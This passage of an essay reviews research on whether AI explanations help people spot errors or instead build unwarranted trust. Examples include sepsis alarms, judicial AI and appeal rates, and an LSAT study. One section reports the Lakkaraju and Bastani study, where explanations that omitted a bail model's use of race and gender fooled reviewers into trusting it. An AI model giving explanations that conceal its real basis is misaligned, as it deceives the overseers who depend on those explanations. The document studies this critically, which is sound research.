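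### When explanations helped

Explanations reduced over-reliance most clearly in the large mazes, which were hard to solve but had answers that were easy to check. They also helped students follow and correct arguments on the LSAT, and people catch mistakes in book reviews that most of them could judge well alone. In each case, people could compare the explanation with something in front of them and recognise a mistake. Explanations did little when checking was as hard as the task, or when people had to guess what a correct explanation would look like.

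Explanations often make people more likely to follow a system, as the adoption claim predicts. But the claim does not predict the opposite effect in the large mazes, where explanations led people to reject more wrong answers. By that claim, greater agreement also counts as success even when the extra agreement is with mistakes.

Under the warrant claim, a good result is that people follow a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong, but the claim alone does not predict when explanations will achieve this. The LSAT students who saw a language model's explanations came close to the ideal, while the physicians who saw citations were far from it.

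Faithfulness does not predict the pattern either. The bar charts described the wrong scores consistently, and people followed those scores more closely. The LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study came from a book and had nothing to do with how the AI chose its answers, yet they had much the same effect as LIME's highlights on the beer reviews. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a more faithful explanation will make its nurses more accurate. This doesn't refute the faithfulness view, which is about whether explanations are true, not whether they improve decisions. The view that explanations are owed to the people affected lacks evidence from these experiments, because none of them gave an explanation to someone who wanted to contest a decision about herself.

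Fok and Weld's thesis, that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify an answer, fits the evidence best. Some of this fit is to be expected, since both of them worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues and developed the thesis to explain such results. The later LSAT experiment is better evidence for it. The thesis explains the results for bar charts and citations less well, because people could have used them to check answers but apparently often did not. It therefore needs a condition from the maze studies, that checking must be easy enough, and the stakes high enough, for people to bother.

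It also implies that no explanation of the sepsis alarm should help a nurse much, since she cannot verify the alarm at the time. A hospital could test this by showing randomly chosen nurses a list of reasons for each alarm, then comparing how many true and false alarms they and the other nurses acted on.

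## Whether gaining trust discourages scrutiny and challenge

An explanation can help a nurse catch a mistake only if she pays attention to it, and she may pay less attention once she trusts the system. Narayanan and Tan (2023) argue in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* that this creates a conflict between making AI explainable and making it trusted, two aims that most people expect to go together. Ferrario and Loi had asked when explanations foster trust, and Narayanan and Tan ask whether explanations can still serve their purpose once people trust the system.

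### The argument from incompatible attitudes

Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Explanations serve the moral purposes people want them for only if decision-makers monitor the system carefully and think critically about its explanations.
2. Trusting a system involves a disposition to put questions about its reliability out of mind.
3. Nobody can take both of these attitudes to the same system at the same time.
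4. So an explanation that wins a decision-maker's trust defeats its own purpose.

The second premise is Nguyen's view of trust as an unquestioning attitude. Narayanan and Tan leave open whether people trust the AI itself or the organisations behind it. They imagine a clinician, Zoe, who helps developers build her own experience into a prescribing tool. If she believes the tool suits her needs, she is more likely to stop questioning it. Hospitals usually have good reason to involve clinicians in development, so the problem can arise without careless users or manipulative developers.

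The first premise is true of only some purposes. Narayanan and Tan accept that investigators can use an explanation to trace a malfunction even if everyone trusted the system until it failed, and that people can use one to contest a decision about themselves. Neither use depends on what Zoe does with the tool's explanations. Some explanations, such as the maze route that turned blue after crossing a wall, also need very little thought. The conflict mainly affects professionals who have to weigh ambiguous reasons while making a decision.

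The second premise depends on a contested definition of trust. *Between map and maze* reviews 82 publications on healthcare AI, of which 12 treat trust as a belief or confidence and 19 as an attitude of willingness. Neither definition requires a person to stop asking questions. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* defines trust as a "provisional and revisable practical attitude" that depends partly on people being able to correct and contest outputs. Trust in this sense is compatible with scrutiny, but it may still reduce scrutiny in practice. A nurse whose trust is provisional may still read the two-hundredth explanation less closely than the first. The argument then depends on a prediction about behaviour, which could be false.

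The third premise is plausible for any one moment, but a nurse can alternate between the attitudes. Suppose she normally answers alarms without question but studies the explanation for one in every 20. The model then deteriorates, and one alarm in ten has a bad reason behind it. Over the next 400 alarms she studies 20 explanations, and the chance that at least one of them shows a bad reason is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

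If she can recognise a bad reason, she will probably discover that something is wrong, but she will have studied only about two of the 40 bad alarms. Occasional scrutiny can protect later patients, but it does not help most of the patients affected in the meantime.

### Experiments on trust and deliberation

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) compared ordinary explanations with a system that made people set out their own views on each aspect of a decision and discuss disagreements with the AI. People trusted this system significantly less (4.47 on average, compared with 5.52) and relied on it less, although they found the two about equally helpful and felt they understood both equally well.

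Trust and deliberation moved in opposite directions, as Narayanan and Tan's argument predicts. But the experiment shows that making people deliberate can lower trust, while their argument requires that winning trust reduces deliberation. The lower trust may also have been justified. The researchers suspect that discussion exposed more disagreements between people and the AI, and they suggest this as a reason people were less satisfied. Such disagreements can also be a good reason to trust an adviser less.

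*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) comes closer to the effect Narayanan and Tan describe, because the explanations that raised trust also led people to make less use of knowledge that the AI lacked. The longer version of the reasoning was a rewritten first-person text that gave three reasons for the AI's decision and none against it. Including reasons against the decision might have left more room for people's own knowledge.

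### Giving trust and scrutiny to different people

Narayanan and Tan suggest that organisations could assign trust and deliberation to different parties. On the sepsis ward, the nurse could answer every alarm without studying the reasons, and a doctor and an engineer could review a sample of explanations each week. This suits a night shift, when the nurse has little time to deliberate.

Review after the fact has costs, though. The reviewers would see a bad alarm days too late to help the patient, and they would not have seen the patient themselves. After a year of uneventful reviews, they too might come to trust the model and scrutinize it less. It would also be unfair to tell a clinician not to question a tool and then hold her liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Tan note that in medicine a regulator could validate such a tool and set the limits of the clinician's liability.

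The hospital or lender could also leave some of the scrutiny to the people its decisions affect. A refused loan applicant has a strong motive to look for mistakes, and she does not have hundreds of other cases to review. But this arrangement works only if the explanation leaves her willing to challenge the decision.

### Fewer appeals in an imagined court case

Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* reports that Colombia's constitutional court uses AI to help decide which appeals to hear, and that a German court has begun using it to prepare template text for judgments on air passengers' claims.

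In a 2026 experiment, researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports the results on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, or emotional confidence in the process, was 2.72 and 3.60 respectively. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

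The explanations may have made the rulings more legitimate. Appeals take time and money, so a court has good reason to want people to accept a fair ruling that goes against them. The researchers found that explanations raised trust mostly by making the procedure seem fairer, and that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations "signal that the court respects people's need to understand".

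The other reading is that explanations made people less likely to challenge a ruling whether or not it was right. Feeling respected is a reason to think well of the court, but it is not evidence that the court got the facts right. Explaining how the AI worked lowered intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 for explaining the outcome, even though a litigant cannot tell from a general account of the system whether it made a mistake in her own case. The explanation could have given people a good reason not to appeal if it included evidence that the system was reliable, but describing how a system works does not by itself show that it is reliable.

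The averages combine sound and mistaken rulings, so they cannot show which reading is right. In an invented example, a court makes 1,000 rulings, 100 of them wrong, and an appeal succeeds only if the ruling was wrong.

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 sound rulings | All appeals | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10% |
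| **Explanation that only reassures** | 35 | 315 | 350 | 10% |
| **Explanation that reveals errors** | 80 | 270 | 350 | 23% |

Both kinds of explanation reduce appeals by 150, but the reassuring one leaves 65 wrong rulings unchallenged and the revealing one leaves 20. Researchers could tell the two apart by planting an error, such as a wrong date, in half of the imagined rulings. If explanations reduced appeals equally with and without the error, the second reading would gain support. A court could also give explanations to randomly chosen litigants and compare how often their appeals succeed with how often other litigants' appeals do.

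Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting affected the people whose cases went through it. People may also be easier to reassure when they only imagine losing a case than when they have lost one.

There is some reason to think AI-assisted rulings will need challenging. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis in which language models argued real appeal cases before another model acting as judge. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge, and more than 90% in the most extreme match-ups. The experiment tested AI as the judge rather than as a judge's assistant. Still, a litigant who lost because the other side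 had a better advocate might receive an accurate summary of the arguments that led to the AI's decision without realizing that better arguments could have changed the result.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let litigants contest a decision: doing so helps correct errors, and it respects their dignity. Someone who cares mainly about dignity might be less troubled by a fall in appeals, provided that litigants had a real chance to respond. But a questionnaire shows only whether litigants felt respected. If a court chose its explanations because they reduced appeals, litigants might feel respected even though the court was steering them away from appealing.

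### Scrutinising a misleading explanation

Narayanan and Tan worry that people will stop thinking about explanations, but even careful thought does not help much if the explanation is misleading. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this with a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They randomly assigned 41 law students to see either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

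Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said yes, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. The figures were 70% and 88% for two explanations that did not mention them. All three explanations agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of cases, so no one could have detected the omission from a fidelity score. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also told the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

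The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences are very large. The students could take as long as they liked, and the reasons they gave showed that they had rightly checked the explanation for race and gender, but they still reached the wrong conclusion about the model. In a follow-up, six other participants could explore various explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. This suggests that people scrutinise a model better when they can choose the questions, though six people are too few to establish this.

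Later work suggests that an explanation can mislead people without being so carefully chosen. The news site DHInsights reports a study of skin images in which explanations from a language model often made people more confident in wrong answers, even when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations poor. The explanations often pointed to ambiguous features of the image, which was enough to convince people without clinical knowledge. Trained clinicians were much harder to persuade. If expertise protects people, patients and litigants are more likely to be misled than the professionals who use these systems.

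### When explaining takes too long

Someone could accept all this and still think people will have to trust AI, because good explanations will often be unavailable. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin argue for this formally. They model each person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find one the listener already has and build a path from it to the new one. For example, an engineer could explain a random forest to a doctor by comparing its many trees to second opinions. But the engineer may not think of this comparison during a short consultation and may start with the mathematics instead.

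Suppose the explainer has N_R concepts and shares N_K of them with the listener, but does not know which. If the explainer tries them one at a time, the expected number of attempts is

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

With 300 concepts, this comes to 10 attempts if they share 29 and 100 if they share only two. The number of attempts also grows with N_R, so if the amount of common ground stays the same, an explainer who knows more takes longer to find it.

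Each failure also suggests to the engineer and doctor that they have less in common than they thought. If they initially consider every amount of overlap equally likely, their first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 1 in 3 chance, and if that fails, the third has a 1 in 4 chance. Suppose success gains them 10 points and each attempt loses them 3. The third attempt has an expected benefit of only 2.5 points, so they should stop after two failures. Even though both want the explanation to succeed, it will fail this way a third of the time. When it does, they will nearly always have shared concepts that they did not find, if the network is large.

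Truong and colleagues say their assumptions favour explanation, because the explainer can move freely between concepts and the listener can accept a path of any length. But their explainer also searches blindly, which makes explanation harder than it would be for a good teacher, who asks what the listener already knows. A few questions about the doctor's work could rule out most of the 300 concepts.

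When explanation fails, people can still reject a system's output or test it instead of trusting the system. Truong and colleagues call trust an "inferior substitute" because a person who merely accepts a claim cannot adapt it to new situations or pass it on properly. They recommend independent checks of an AI system's record, similar to the record that makes people trust calculators. They worry more that people may come to trust a language model because of its glib explanations and then ask for fewer explanations. Narayanan and Tan predict a similar effect.

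### Whose interests trust serves

If trust makes people ask fewer questions, it benefits the organisations that would otherwise have to answer them. In an article separate from their meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis argue that discussions of trusting AI often become a push to make people trust it. They use Dwyer's distinction between trust enforcement, which presents selected information to instil trust, and trust empowerment, which gives people all the information they need and lets them decide. *The epistemologies of trust* identifies four worldviews in debates about trustworthy AI, including a critical one that sets trust against power.

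According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, apps that assess symptoms give explanations so that people will trust the apps enough to follow their advice on where to seek care, which reduces the burden on the health system. The user wants to know what is causing her symptoms. These aims often coincide, and keeping people with minor illnesses out of emergency departments benefits both them and the public. But if the app wrongly tells her to stay at home, a persuasive explanation makes things worse for her.

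The usual reply is that serious researchers have only wanted warranted trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Asan and colleagues, who hold that clinicians' trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues count distrust of a bad model as a success. On this view, the objection that gaining trust discourages scrutiny applies to using explanations to increase adoption, but not to using them to support warranted trust.

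This is a good defence of the goal, but a weaker one of what researchers and developers do. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites a finding by Mehrotra and colleagues that only 14% of studies on appropriate trust consider distrust. A study that measures only how much trust rises can easily count unwarranted trust as a benefit. Developers gain from warranted trust in a good model, but they can also gain from unwarranted trust in a bad one, at least until something goes wrong. Fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation gives them some reason to reveal faults, but someone has to find those faults first, which is less likely if users have stopped looking.

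Warranted trust does not remove the problem that Narayanan and Tan describe, either. In March, a nurse may have excellent reasons to stop questioning the sepsis model, but those reasons may no longer hold in June, after the hospital opens its cancer ward, so somebody has to keep checking the model. If a developer says warranted trust is the goal, a hospital could ask, before buying the model, for the results of the test that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed.
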